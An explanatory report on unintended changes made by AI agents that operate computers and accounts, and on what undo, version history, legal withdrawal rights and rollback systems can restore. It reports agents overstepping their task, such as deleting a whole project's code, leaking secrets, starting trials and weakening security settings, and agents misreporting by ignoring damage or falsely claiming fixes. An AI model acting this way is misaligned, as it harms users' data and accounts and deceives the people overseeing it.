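Reports from users come from everyday use, but they can't supply a rate. In their study of Reddit posts and interviews, Zhang and colleagues searched for posts with combinations of terms that included "mistake" and "fault". They read 1,850 posts and kept the 221 that concerned unintended consequences of agents working through graphical interfaces. This 12% share doesn't measure how often sessions go badly, because the researchers searched for problems and counted posts rather than sessions.

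The reports do provide details that benchmarks tend to miss. When one person asked an agent about the weather, it began operating the computer, and the person wondered whether it was about to change the system language. Another agent stopped partway through a coding demonstration to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park. If it had been signed in to a photo site, those views could have gone into the user's history. A third kept opening something and backing out for a very long time. On a site that creates a record whenever somebody clicks "New", this could leave dozens of empty records.

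The largest collection of incidents concerns files rather than online accounts. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) gathered 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 about coding agents, which work directly on a user's computer files. Of these reports, 205 came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. They removed duplicates and every case in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label the whole set, then reviewed its work.

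Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm and 49 demonstrated a way to attack an agent. The researchers analysed consequences only in these 207, because the other 83 pointed out flaws that had not demonstrably hurt anyone. Agents had most often overwritten files (44%) or deleted them (39%), and the other 17% were leaks of secrets such as passwords. In 42% of cases, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. In 50 of the 290 reports, the agent seemed to understand its task but went too far. One agent was told to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all the project's code.

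In reports that made clear what the user knew, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, 10% found out later and 8% remained unaware. (The total is 101% because of rounding.) At first glance, people usually seem to notice when an agent damages something, which is reassuring.

But the sample can't support that conclusion, because users who never notice a change can't report it. The cases in the 8% came from security researchers and typically involved an agent silently passing on login details. Suppose agents make 100 harmful changes, and users notice and report 50 of them. If researchers uncover two of the other 50, the public record contains 52 cases. Users noticed the change in 96% of those cases, although they noticed only half of all the changes.

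Files are also easier to monitor than accounts. If an agent deletes source code, the program may stop working the same day, but a disabled notification gives no such sign. People probably notice a smaller share of the changes in their online accounts than Zhong and colleagues found for files, although the study doesn't test this.

The user also can't count on the agent to report the change. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened. In 21% it acknowledged the damage and apologised, and in 11% it made false claims, such as having fixed faults that were still there. These percentages also come from incidents that somebody reported, so they don't describe agents in general. They are still a reason not to treat a cheerful closing summary as evidence that the account is unchanged.

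The collection also doesn't record how much agents were used overall, so it can't be used to calculate a rate. Coding agents have millions of users, and 158 confirmed incidents in two years could mean that harm is rare or that few people report it.

### What confirmations catch and what they miss

The main protection users see is the confirmation request, where the agent stops before an important step and asks whether to continue. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) scores how well models do this while operating a computer, with 1.00 as the best score.

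| Model | Financial transaction | High-stakes communication | General confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

The results for money are as good as they can be, but the general score has not improved since GPT-5.2. If 0.94 is the chance that the agent asks when it should, and each occasion is independent, it has only about a 54% chance of asking on all of ten occasions. In the same card, GPT-5.5 scores 0.90 for avoiding accidental destruction of data, and far lower for cleanly reverting its own changes.

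These scores measure whether a model follows its policy. OpenAI sets the policy's rules for high-risk actions, and developers who build on the model can adjust when it must get approval. Changing a notification setting may therefore require approval in one product but not in another that runs on the same model.

This suggests that confirmations protect users from unwanted purchases and messages, but not from unwanted drafts, page views and changed settings. The evidence partly supports this. In OpenAI's office tests, adding the policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about 80%, and two other GPT-5.6 models improved by similar amounts. In benchmark runs by Rosset and colleagues, all six combinations of agent and benchmark had side effects from changes the agents made on the way to checkout, while five had no transaction errors, to three decimal places. However, a purchase may not have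 been possible in runs without a usable account or payment card.

Messages fit this pattern less well. The policy reduced Sol's unauthorised messages to outsiders by only about 35%, and 8.4% of the tests still ended with one. The high score for "high-stakes communication" in the GPT-5.5 card may depend on the model recognising that the stakes are high. Many messages a user wouldn't want sent look routine, such as a question to a shop's customer service.

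The confirmation policy also prevents some changes to settings. With the policy, the share of tests in which Sol weakened security fell from 8.1% to 1.9%. Such a policy can evidently protect a setting when the people who wrote the policy thought of that setting or when the change looks dangerous. The inference is most convincing for everyday preferences, drafts and page views, but neither card reports a test of those.

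Asking permission would not help with some of these changes. An agent can ask only about changes it expects to make, so it could not ask about most accidental drafts and empty documents. A user who has asked an agent to learn a shop's layout also would not want to approve each of 25 product pages.

Asking about everything also causes problems. People interviewed by Zhang and colleagues complained that agents were so slow and asked for confirmation so often that users might as well have done the task themselves. Zhong and colleagues report that users of coding agents who face frequent requests often approve them all without reading, or switch to a setting nicknamed "YOLO mode", in which the agent doesn't ask. Requiring approval for every draft could therefore weaken the protection for purchases, which currently works best.

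In the invented shop account, the trial membership is the clearest case for asking the user to confirm, because it leads to a charge. An agent that asked about the trial, was told "no" and otherwise behaved as before would have followed a typical policy, but it would still have left the other five changes and the 25 page views.

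## What can an application's own undo and version history restore?

The owner of the invented shop account could reverse most of the agent's changes in a few minutes if they had a list of them. They would discard the draft, delete the made-up address, remove the two items from the cart, turn the notification back on and cancel the trial. But most users don't have such a list, and some of these steps leave traces. Applications have their own tools for reversing changes, but each covers only part of an account, often for only a few weeks.

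This section relies on product documentation and, for subscriptions, the law. The documentation describes what companies say their tools do, but it doesn't measure how much people recover after an agent has used their account.

### Four tools for going back

**The undo stack** is a list of recent actions that an application can reverse, starting with the newest. In most web applications it sits in the memory of the open page, so closing or reloading the page empties it. If an agent worked in its own browser window, the user who opens the same document later usually starts with an empty stack. Undo also mostly covers editing. Ctrl+Z removes a typed word, but on a typical settings page it does nothing to a switch. (These are inferences from ordinary web design.)

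**The trash** keeps deleted items for a limited time. Notion, an application for notes and shared databases, keeps deleted pages for 30 days by default, according to Notion's *Delete & restore content*. Gmail also keeps deleted messages for 30 days, according to Google's *Gmail messages are missing*. Salesforce, which companies use to store customer records, keeps deleted records for 15 days, according to Salesforce's *Restoring Deleted Records*. During these periods, the user can restore something an agent deleted. The trash doesn't remove items the agent created, though the user can move them there.

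**Version history** usually keeps earlier versions of a document's contents. Google's *Find what's changed in a file* explains how to restore an earlier version of a document or spreadsheet, but it doesn't mention restoring earlier sharing settings. Suppose an agent opens the "Share" window to see the options and makes a document available to anyone with the link. Restoring yesterday's version would bring back the earlier text, but anyone with the link could probably still open the document.

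**The audit log** records who did what and when, and is normally for administrators. It can show that the agent turned on link sharing, but someone still has to turn it off.

### Drafts and documents

The agent's draft to customer service is easy to remove. Gmail deletes discarded drafts permanently, without moving them to the trash first, as the software company Ablebits notes in *How to recover a deleted draft in Gmail*. This is a problem if the user discards the wrong draft. Administrators of Google Workspace, Google's package for organisations, can restore mail that a user permanently deleted within the past 25 days, but Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email* lists deleted drafts among the things they can't restore.

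The damage is worse if the agent types into a draft the user had already started. Gmail has no version history for drafts, so once autosave replaces the old text, that text is typically gone, according to Ablebits. An agent that selects a paragraph and types "test" over it could therefore destroy the paragraph without using a delete command.

Shared documents have better protection. In Google Docs, a user can open an earlier version, see who changed what, and restore it or save it as a separate copy. However, Google warns that it may occasionally merge revisions. A file's owner can also permanently delete its history, and presumably so can an agent signed in as the owner. Google doesn't merge named versions, and the command for deleting the history doesn't remove them. Naming a version before each exploratory session is therefore an easy precaution, and a document can have up to 40 named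 versions and a spreadsheet up to 15.

Version history may also lack a copy of the page as it was just before the agent started. Notion records a version every 10 minutes during active editing, and another two minutes after the last edit. Suppose Notion records versions at 10:00 and 10:10, the user stops typing at 10:04, and the agent starts at 10:05. If the timer is the same for everyone who edits the page, no version shows the page as the user left it, because the 10:00 version lacks the user's last four minutes of work and the 10:10 version includes the agent's changes. Waiting a few minutes before starting the agent would avoid this.

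Restoring a Notion database brings back its pages and their properties (fields such as a date or status), but not the text inside those pages. If an agent has altered the text of 40 pages, the user has to restore each page separately. Notion also warns that restoring a database may affect how other people see it.

Other products draw the line elsewhere:

- In Wix, a website builder, going back to an earlier version of a site restores its pages, code and even permissions. The site's databases stay as they are, so deleted data doesn't return, according to Wix's *About Site History*.
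- In Optimizely, which companies use to manage web content, restoring a published version brings back the content without its metadata. Optimizely's *Restoring Content Version History Without Erasing Metadata* recommends restoring the unpublished version just before it, which is functionally identical but keeps the metadata.
- Google Keep, a note-taking application, lets users download earlier versions as text files. Images don't appear in them, as Google's *Find version history for notes* states.

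A user can't assume much about what a "version history" menu item would restore, so it's worth trying on an unimportant document before an agent starts work on an important one.

### Records and carts

The made-up address is also simple to delete, provided the user finds it before the next order. It would be harder if the agent had edited the user's real address instead. Shops seldom keep earlier versions of an address, so the user would have to remember the old one or find it in an old order confirmation. The cart is similar. Taking out two unwanted items is easy, but if the agent had removed an item or changed a quantity, the shop would probably have no earlier cart to show. (Both points are inferred from how shops usually work.)

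Google Contacts keeps deleted contacts in the trash for 30 days, according to Google's *Edit or delete contacts*. It can also restore the whole contact list to how it was at a time the user chooses within the past 30 days. This would remove any contacts an agent had invented since then, even if nobody knew which ones they were. But it would also undo the user's own changes since then, and Google notes that it can't bring back contacts permanently deleted from the trash.

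Business records are harder to restore because they are connected. Salesforce's *Deleting Records* explains that deleting one record can also delete others that depend on it. Restoring a record within the 15 days brings back many of its connections. But Flosum, a company that sells Salesforce tools, says in its guide to recovering records that Salesforce restores a link to another record only if nobody has replaced it with a different one in the meantime.

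If an agent changes a Salesforce record rather than deleting it, field history stores the old and new values, but only if an administrator has already turned it on and chosen to track the changed field. Administrators can choose up to 20 fields for each type of record. Salesforce's *Get started with Field Audit Trail* gives the retention period as 18 months on the screen and 24 months through the API, the interface that other programs use. The trade site Salesforce Ben notes that for some types of field, the history shows only who made a change and when.

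In Salesforce, deleting a record also deletes its field history. Salesforce's *Field Audit Trail* describes a paid extension that copies the history of up to 200 fields for each type of record to an archive, which survives the deletion. To keep that history, an organisation would have to buy and set up the extension before letting agents explore its records.

### Most settings have no history

The user can turn the disabled notification back on with one click, if they know it was disabled. But most applications store only the current value of a preference, so after the agent changes it, the user can't look up what it was before. This too is an inference from common design, but it's easy to check by looking for a record of previous settings in any online shop.

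Anyone who knows that an on/off switch was changed can work out its earlier value, but a change to a menu of five options leaves four possibilities. A page with 12 switches has 4,096 possible arrangements, and few people could say which one they had. "Reset to defaults" restores the company's choices, which may differ from the user's earlier settings.

In software for organisations, audit logs fill part of this gap. Notion's *Audit log events* lists hundreds of kinds of event, including changes to page permissions, to public sharing and to whether members can export data. Its account events cover changes to a user's email address, password and profile picture, but not to notification preferences. So if the agent had disabled a notification in Notion instead of in the shop, the log might not show it. The list also gives no way to reverse the events it describes.

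Access to the log is also limited, because Notion lists it as a feature of its most expensive plan. According to an unofficial copy of Notion's help page *Audit log*, entries last up to 365 days, and administrators can filter them by person or agent. The filter probably won't distinguish an agent working in the user's own browser from the user, because both would use the same login.

Salesforce keeps a similar log of administrators' setup changes, going back at least 180 days, according to an older edition of Salesforce's *SetupAuditTrail*. The log shows who changed a login policy and when. But it doesn't record individual field values before and after the change, as the software company Gearset points out in its *Salesforce Audit Trail and Field History Tracking complete setup guide*. An administrator could see that an agent had changed a policy and still not know what to change it back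 to.

In Google Workspace, most log entries last six months, and administrators can neither delete them nor change that period, according to Google's *Data retention and lag times*. An agent with administrator rights therefore couldn't erase the record of its own session. However, calendar events can take a couple of hours to appear in the log, and in rare cases an event never appears, so a check made straight after the session could miss something.

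The agent's screenshots are a better source for old values. The one it received just before it moved a switch normally shows the switch in its old position. If whoever runs the agent keeps these screenshots, the user can look up the old value in them. If not, the user can take screenshots of the settings pages before the session starts.

### What returns, and for how long

The table summarises the main tools. Its last column shows whether someone has to supply information that the application doesn't keep. The last two rows are inferred from common practice.

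| What returns | What does not | Until when | Who must know the old value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deleted Notion page | Pages that have passed both periods | 30 days in the trash, then 30 days in which workspace owners on the Enterprise plan can restore it | Nobody |
| The earlier contents of a Notion page | Text inside a database's pages, if the user restores only the database | 7, 30 or 90 days, or no limit, depending on the plan | Nobody, but the user must pick the right version |
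| The earlier contents of a file in Google Docs or Sheets | Versions that Google has merged or the owner has deleted | No fixed period stated | Nobody, but the user must pick the right version |
| A deleted Gmail message (Google) | Discarded drafts | 30 days, then 25 more for Workspace administrators | Nobody for messages; the user for drafts |
| The whole list in Google Contacts | Contacts permanently deleted from the trash | 30 days | Nobody, but the user must know when the agent started |
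| A deleted Salesforce record | Links that somebody has since replaced | 15 days | Nobody |
| Nothing by itself, but Salesforce shows old values of tracked fields | Fields that nobody chose to track | 18 months on the screen, 24 through the API | Nobody for most tracked fields; the user for the rest |
| Nothing by itself, but Notion's audit log shows many changes to permissions and settings | The earlier permission or setting | Up to 365 days | Whoever chose the setting |
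| Nothing, for an ordinary preference in a shop | The earlier value | No period | The user, or whoever kept a screenshot |
| Nothing, for a changed cart | Removed items and old quantities | No period | The user |

Large organisations can extend some of these periods. Notion, for example, lets owners of Enterprise workspaces keep pages for up to 10 years in each of the two stages of deletion. For everyone else, the periods are short compared with the time it can take to notice a problem. In the invented shop account, the user would probably notice nothing until the membership charge after 30 days. If the agent had explored other applications in the same session, the relevant page history in a free Notion workspace would by then have been gone for more than three weeks, and any Salesforce records it had deleted would have been gone for two. Gmail would be about to delete whatever the agent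 had put in the trash.

### What cancelling a subscription does

Cancelling a subscription is a compensating action. It stops the subscription from continuing, but it doesn't restore the account to its state before the agent clicked.

Notion's *Paid plan trials* says that a customer can cancel a trial at any point and then moves to the free plan when it ends. Letting a trial run out without doing anything is riskier. A Google Workspace trial automatically becomes a paid subscription if the customer has entered payment details. If nobody has set up billing by the end, Google suspends the account, which is inconvenient for anyone who has started to keep work in it.

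Cancelling a subscription after the first charge doesn't by itself bring a refund. According to Notion's *Pricing*, a customer who cancels keeps the paid features until the end of the billing cycle. Customers who signed up by mistake can get a full refund if they ask for it and downgrade within three days on monthly billing, or within 30 days on annual billing. If an agent starts a monthly plan on a Friday evening, the user has until Monday evening to notice.

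An agent can also raise the bill on an existing subscription. In Notion, adding a member to a paid workspace with no free seats creates a charge for the rest of the billing period. Removing the member frees the seat for somebody else, but Notion doesn't credit the charge. It will refund the charge for a member added by accident if the customer removes them and writes to Notion within three days of the invoice. An agent that tests the "Invite" button with a colleague's address could cost the user money, and even after a refund, the colleague would have received the invitation.

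Some effects of a trial remain even after a prompt cancellation and a full refund. Many services allow each customer only one trial, so the agent may have used up an offer the user had planned to take before Christmas to try the shop's membership. The welcome message is already in the user's mailbox, and the sign-up may have added the user to a mailing list. The shop will normally keep a record that the customer joined and left.

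### The right to withdraw in the EU and the US

The EU's Consumer Rights Directive gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online contracts without giving a reason, regardless of the company's refund policy. For services, including subscriptions, the 14 days start when the consumer makes the contract. Since June 2026, businesses that sell through a website or app have also had to let consumers withdraw there, typically with a button. But a consumer who asked for a service to start immediately may have to pay for the part already provided, and a consumer can lose the right to withdraw from digital content by agreeing to immediate access. Notion applies the rule by giving EU customers 14 days instead of three to get a full refund on a monthly plan.

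This protection can fail with the shop's 30-day trial, because the 14 days begin when the agent starts the trial and end 16 days before the first charge. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving Sofatutor, an online learning platform that also offered 30 free days. It decided that consumers don't get a second right to withdraw when a free trial becomes a paid subscription, provided that the company told them clearly at the start that they would have to pay after the trial. If it didn't, they can withdraw again when the paid period begins.

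That condition is hard to apply when an agent signs up, because the shop may have displayed the price clearly, but only the agent saw it. A user could argue that the shop never informed them. The shop could reply that it informed whoever was using the account and couldn't tell who that was. The judgment doesn't settle this, because the case didn't involve an agent. The shop's argument seems stronger, since a business can hardly do more than put the price on the page.

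US federal law gives buyers no general right to change their minds about an online purchase. The Federal Trade Commission's "cooling-off" rule gives buyers three days to cancel certain sales, such as those made at their home, but it doesn't cover purchases made entirely online. For subscriptions that renew automatically, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 requires online sellers to disclose the terms clearly, obtain the consumer's "express informed consent" before charging them, and provide a simple way to stop further charges. The Act doesn't entitle consumers to a refund just because they regret signing up.

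In 2024, the FTC adopted a stricter "click-to-cancel" rule, which would have required businesses to make cancelling as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, days before its main provisions were due to take effect. Some states have their own requirements. California, for example, requires businesses that accept sign-ups online to let customers cancel online.

Neither the EU directive nor the 2010 Act has a special rule for subscriptions that an AI agent starts. In the EU, whether the agent's click binds the user depends mainly on each country's contract law. If the click is binding, the right to withdraw should apply as usual, because a consumer who withdraws doesn't have to explain how they came to sign up. If it isn't, there is no contract to withdraw from. Within the 14 days, a user has little reason to argue about whether the click was binding, because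 withdrawing is quicker.

US law is more explicit about software that makes contracts. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract isn't invalid merely because an "electronic agent" took part in forming it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. That attribution is debatable if the agent bought a paid membership when the user had only asked it to learn how the shop works. It is also debatable whether a user who never saw the terms gave "express informed consent". Cancelling before the first charge is much safer than relying on either argument.

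### Why undo fails when the unwanted change isn't the last one

Ordinary undo is linear, meaning it reverses changes from newest to oldest and can't skip any. This works well for someone who notices a mistake at once, but after an exploratory session the user may keep working for days before noticing what the agent did.

Suppose the shop lets customers store a note for the courier. It starts as "Leave parcels at the back door."

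| Step | Change | Note afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent adds "test" to see whether the field accepts text | Leave parcels at the back door. test |
| 2 | The user replaces "back door" with "garage" | Leave parcels at the garage. test |
| 3 | The user adds "Ring first." | Leave parcels at the garage. test Ring first. |

The user now notices "test" and presses undo. The first undo removes "Ring first." and the second restores "back door" in place of "garage". Only the third removes "test", and by then the user has lost both of their own changes. Redo doesn't help, because it reapplies the changes in their original order, beginning with "test".

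If the original note is *S*, the agent's change is *a*, and the user's two changes are *b* and *c*, the note is now *c*(*b*(*a*(*S*))). Undo can reach *b*(*a*(*S*)), *a*(*S*) and *S*. The user wants *c*(*b*(*S*)), the note with their own changes but not the agent's. The note has never been in that state, so version history can't contain it either, even if the shop saved a copy after every keystroke.

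In such a short note, the user would just delete the word "test", which is easy because it is obviously out of place and neither of the later changes depends on it. Some products make this kind of repair easier in longer documents. In Notion, a user can copy individual blocks, such as a paragraph or a list item, from an old version into the current page. This is useful when the agent has deleted or damaged a few paragraphs and the rest of the page has since changed.

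Tools that restore everything at once undo the user's changes along with the agent's. Google is testing a command in Drive that returns files to earlier versions from the past 25 days, but the user can't select individual files, and files made in Docs or Slides aren't included. Google Contacts has a similar command that restores the whole contact list. If an agent adds an invented contact on Monday and the user corrects three phone numbers on Tuesday, restoring Sunday's list removes the contact and all three corrections. Deleting the contact by hand keeps the corrections, but the user has to know which contact to delete.

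## What can automatic rollback restore?

The owner of the invented shop account would have to find the agent's changes and reverse them by hand. Several research groups have built agents that go back by themselves after a mistake, mostly so that the agent can get out of a dead end and finish its task. The groups report how many tasks the agents completed, but none reports what remained in an account afterwards. They tested on live websites, copies of websites, phone emulators, desktops and folders of files, so most of what follows about a real signed-in account is inference.

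Automatic rollback can work in three ways:

- **Checkpoints.** The system saves a copy of the machine, the browser or a set of files, then lets the agent continue. If something goes wrong, it discards the current state and loads the copy.
- **Navigation.** The agent presses "Back" or opens the address of an earlier page. If that page depended on earlier steps, the agent resets the application and repeats them.
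- **Compensating actions.** For each change, the agent makes a new change that offsets it, such as deleting an address it created. It normally starts with the latest change.

How much a rollback restores depends on where the change is. It may be in internal state, which is what the agent or its machine holds, such as files and notes. It may be in the workflow, which is the agent's position in a task, such as page three of a form. Or it may be an external effect, which is a change outside what the rollback covers. For a checkpoint of the user's laptop, any change on an online shop's server is external. None of the six systems described below reverses external effects. Ding and colleagues, who coded 435 works for their survey, call rollback the rarest capability in the life cycle of an agent's stored information. They found more research on accumulating and retrieving that information than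 on recovering it.

### Going back to an earlier page

The simplest design, which later papers call WebRollback, comes from *Enhancing Web Agents with Explicit Rollback Mechanisms* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025). After each action, a language model judges whether the agent should continue or go back. If it should go back, the model picks one page from a list of all earlier pages. The program then opens that page's recorded web address and drops the later steps from the agent's record. A single jump can go back several steps, unlike an ordinary "Back" command, which goes back one.

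The tests used two sets of tasks on live websites, WebVoyager and Mind2Web-Live. With Llama 3.3 70B, WebRollback raised the share of tasks completed in full from 38.1% to 44.3% on WebVoyager and from 20.9% to 24.1% on Mind2Web-Live. With Qwen2.5 72B, the gains were between two and three percentage points, and the WebVoyager gain was smaller than the spread between runs. WebRollback also jumped less often than an older method that always moves to the page with the highest score, averaging 3.2 jumps per task against 5.3 with Llama on WebVoyager.

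Reopening an earlier URL reloads the page but doesn't restore the account to its earlier state. If the agent puts an item in the cart and returns to the product page this way, the item stays in the cart. Zhang, Fang and colleagues acknowledge that irreversible changes can make going back much harder or impossible. Each return is also a new page request, so the shop would probably log another view.

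*PrecogUI* (Kang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate system for phone agents. In emulators that can save and load their state, the system loads a checkpoint. Elsewhere, it uses controls such as "Back", "Close" or "Home", then checks the screen to confirm whether it has reached the last stable point. If that fails, it restarts the test task. The table shows how often this happened in three sets of long tasks.

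| Measure | AndroidControl-High | GUI-Odyssey | InterfereBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a recovery | 12.4% | 15.3% | 18.6% |
| Share of those that resumed successfully | 69.7% | 73.1% | 71.2% |
| All runs that needed a restart | 1.8% | 2.4% | 2.7% |

These tests excluded purchases, messages and other operations with real-world side effects. Kang and colleagues don't claim that their system can restore an app on a physical phone after such an operation, and they recommend that a released product ask the user before performing one. The figure of roughly 70% therefore measures how often the agent recovered in tasks limited to reversible actions. PrecogUI also saves a screenshot before each action, which can't restore an app but could show the owner how a switch was set.

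PrecogUI's retries could add residue. The system checks whether an action worked partly by comparing the types and positions of the controls on the screen. If almost nothing has moved and the system classifies the step as failed, it tries the action again in a slightly different way. But a notification switch has the same type and position whether it is on or off. If the system misclassified a successful tap, a second tap would reverse the change, while a second tap on "Save" could create a second address. However, PrecogUI also instructs the agent to avoid pop-up buttons such as "Start trial" unless the task requires them. In the shop account, that rule might do more good than the rollback.

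### When a program maps a whole site

*SynWeaver* (Wang, Hao and Yang, 2026) uses backtracking for a different purpose. Its program maps what the controls on a website do, so that models can write training tasks from the map. After exploring what a control leads to, the program has to return to try the next one. If the click opened a new tab, the program closes it. If the page changed in the same tab, it uses the browser's history. When neither works, it repeats the shortest route from the start page.

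The program also fills in and submits forms, and none of its three ways of going back can withdraw a submitted form. It has a list of controls it must not touch, but the examples given are for logging out and deleting the account, not saving an address. This was acceptable on the five test websites the researchers mapped, because a researcher can reset them, but in the shop the submitted forms would leave records.

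Wang and colleagues' program tries to trigger each kind of control only once, and in a list of similar product cards it explores one representative card. It would therefore probably add one product to the shop's cart instead of one per card.

The program compares page states to decide whether an action has led somewhere new. This comparison has to ignore small differences, or every new price would look like a new page. But the differences it ignores can matter in an account. For example, a comparison that removed digits would treat a cart with 1 item and a cart with 2 items as the same. It would be useful for finding pages with new functions, but it couldn't confirm that a rollback had worked.

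### How WebOperator recognises a change

Dihan and colleagues built WebOperator around the distinction between temporary and persistent state. It can return to earlier pages as long as it has detected only temporary changes.

It looks for persistent changes twice. Before an action, it applies a few quick rules. If nobody is signed in, it treats the action as harmless. Otherwise, it treats clicks on links and most other elements as harmless, but clicks on buttons as suspicious unless the button is disabled, opens a pop-up, or has a label that suggests moving around the site, such as "back", "search" or "refresh". It also treats pressing Enter after typing as suspicious, because this often submits a form.

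After the action, WebOperator checks the requests that the browser sent. It treats GET requests as changing nothing and POST, PUT, PATCH or DELETE requests as changing something. This second check confirmed only about 37% of the actions that the first had flagged. It can mistake a search sent by POST for a change and miss a page view that the server logs after a GET, although Dihan and colleagues describe the check as definitive.

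When WebOperator confirms a change, it marks all earlier states as invalid and makes the current page its new starting point. This is sensible for searching, because an earlier page may no longer match what the server holds, but it doesn't restore anything. If the agent saves the made-up address, the address stays in the address book and WebOperator continues from there.

The order in which WebOperator tries actions may protect the account more than rollback does. It tries safe actions first and puts off suspicious ones. When its queue gets too long, it drops every suspicious action except the most promising one. An agent that can find what it needs by reading pages may therefore never press "Save address", though one that has to learn everything the shop can do would still press it eventually.

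If only temporary state has changed, WebOperator returns to an earlier page as follows:

1. It finds the nearest earlier page that has its own address and looks the same after a refresh.
2. It opens that address in a second browser tab.
3. It repeats the remaining steps there, such as scrolling or filling in a field.
4. Before each step, it compares part of the page with a stored snapshot.
5. If they differ, it closes the new tab and gives up that path. If everything matches, it continues in the new tab and closes the old one.

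Dihan and colleagues call the page in step 1 a checkpoint, although it is only an address and not a saved copy.

With GPT-4o, WebOperator completed 54.6% of the 812 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark that runs on copies of websites. It went back at least once in about 40% of the tasks it completed. On 129 tasks from real websites, it completed 63.6%, compared with 48.8% for an earlier agent, AgentOccam.

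A smaller test on 155 WebArena tasks measured each part's contribution. Adding a simple search that could backtrack lowered success from 54.8% to 51.6%. The rules for detecting changes and the direct jumps to URLs did not change that rate. A better method for choosing actions raised it to 58.7%, and the second tab raised it to 60.0%, a gain of only two tasks. Dihan and colleagues warn that on websites that change a lot, the snapshots may never match, so the agent can only go forward.

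### Does a second tab protect the account?

If the replay in the second tab fails, the agent still has its old page in the first tab, with the same scroll position and half-completed form. Dihan and colleagues write that a failed attempt leaves the main environment unchanged, and they regard the second tab as a backup for when their checks miss a change.

This is true of the page but not of the account. Tabs in the same browser normally share cookies, so the shop's server treats both as the same signed-in customer. WebOperator also uses extra tabs to check whether an address exists, and Dihan and colleagues mention that these tabs keep the user's sign-in. Any changes the replay makes on the server therefore affect the user's account, and closing the tab doesn't undo them.

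Suppose WebOperator returns to the shop's contact form in a second tab, types the message again, and finds that the next part of the page has changed. It abandons the attempt and closes the tab. If the shop saves text as the customer types, the server may already have saved a second draft to the account.

WebOperator reduces this risk. It invalidates all earlier states when it confirms a change, so a replay shouldn't include any action with a confirmed effect. A replay can still repeat ordinary page views and actions whose changes WebOperator didn't detect, such as typing text that the page saved after a delay.

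The snapshots wouldn't reliably reveal these changes either, because WebOperator uses them to check whether the next action still makes sense, not whether the account has changed. It compares only the control it is about to use and the nearby parts of the page's structure, so it could miss a cart counter deep inside the page header going from 1 to 2.

The address check could also add residue. It can load a page that the agent later decides not to visit, so the shop might log more than 25 views. If a badly designed site cancels a newsletter subscription when someone opens a link, checking that link would cancel it. A separate browser that wasn't signed in would avoid these problems, but it couldn't reach the pages the user wants the agent to learn. A test account would be better, if the shop allows one.

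### Restoring files and whole desktops

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses checkpoints for agents that work on files. Before each decision by the model, it records the state of the working folder and the agent's context, the text the model works from. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier checkpoint and write a note about what it has learned. AgentRewind then restores files the agent changed or deleted, removes files it created, brings back the earlier context and adds the note.

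When AgentRewind goes back to a checkpoint, it copies the results of the steps before it from a log instead of repeating them. If one of those steps sent a message, AgentRewind doesn't send it again. This is a major advantage over replay.

In one task, an agent had to repair a program for reading astronomical images while preserving six deliberately damaged test files. It ran a tool with the wrong setting, and the tool overwrote all six. An agent that couldn't roll back tried to recreate them, but the new files didn't match the originals, and it failed the task. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before it ran the tool. It got the original files back, kept its earlier repairs and completed the task.

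The table shows the share of 82 engineering tasks that GPT-5.4 completed with different versions of the system.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No going back | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| Without restoring the agent's context | 65.9% |
| Without the note | 51.2% |

In the third row, the agent did worse when its context was rewound but its files weren't than when neither was rewound. An agent that rewinds after changing a shop account might also do worse, because AgentRewind can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. The agent would return to a point before it had saved the address, but the shop would still have the address. This comparison is only suggestive, since the tasks involved files, not accounts.

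*TClone* extends checkpoints to a whole desktop, including open programs, windows, memory and browser data. It pauses the desktop briefly, records its state and starts a copy for the agent to work in. At first, the copy shares most of its memory with the original, and the system duplicates a piece of memory only when one of them changes it. The user can discard the copy, return it to an earlier version or bring its results into the real desktop.

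This sharing makes copying quick enough to do often. TClone created copies up to 4.9 times faster than a conventional virtual machine and 3.4 times faster than CRIU, a standard tool for saving and restoring running programs. With 16 copies running at once, copying took about 10 seconds, compared with more than 50 with CRIU. People are unlikely to save a checkpoint before every risky click if each one takes half a minute.

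TClone closes connections to outside servers whenever it makes a copy, so each copy has to reconnect. This prevents a server from confusing two copies that share one connection. But the browser's cookies are copied with the desktop, so each copy could presumably sign in to the shop as the same customer. If four copies test the address form, the account could get four new addresses. Discarding three of the desktops wouldn't remove any of the addresses.

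The paper states that TClone doesn't roll back emails or online payments. It suggests restricting a copy's network access, delaying its external actions or asking the user to approve them. Any of these could protect the shop account but would also limit exploration, because an agent can't learn how the shop responds to a form unless the form is sent.

A desktop checkpoint can restore whatever a site stores only in the browser, such as the cart of a visitor without an account. It would also restore the browser's old history, which might be unhelpful. The shop would keep its list of the 25 product pages, but the list on the user's computer would disappear, leaving the user with less evidence that the agent had been there.

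### Offsetting changes one at a time

Because none of these methods can reset the shop's server, the agent has to request the opposite changes from the shop. *Sagas* (1987), by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, works out this principle for database operations that run so long that locking all the data until the end would hold up everyone else. It splits such an operation into steps T1, T2, T3 and so on, and pairs each with a compensating step C1, C2, C3. If the operation has to stop after T3, the system runs C3, C2 and C1 in that order.

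Each step takes effect immediately, so other people may see or use its result before the system compensates for it. Compensation therefore offsets the step's intended effect but may not restore the database exactly, as when a trial is cancelled.

To roll back a change, an agent has to know that it made the change, what the opposite action is, and any details that action requires, such as the old setting. The opposite action also has to still be available. An agent that doesn't notice an autosaved draft, for example, won't know to delete it, however good its cleanup routine is.

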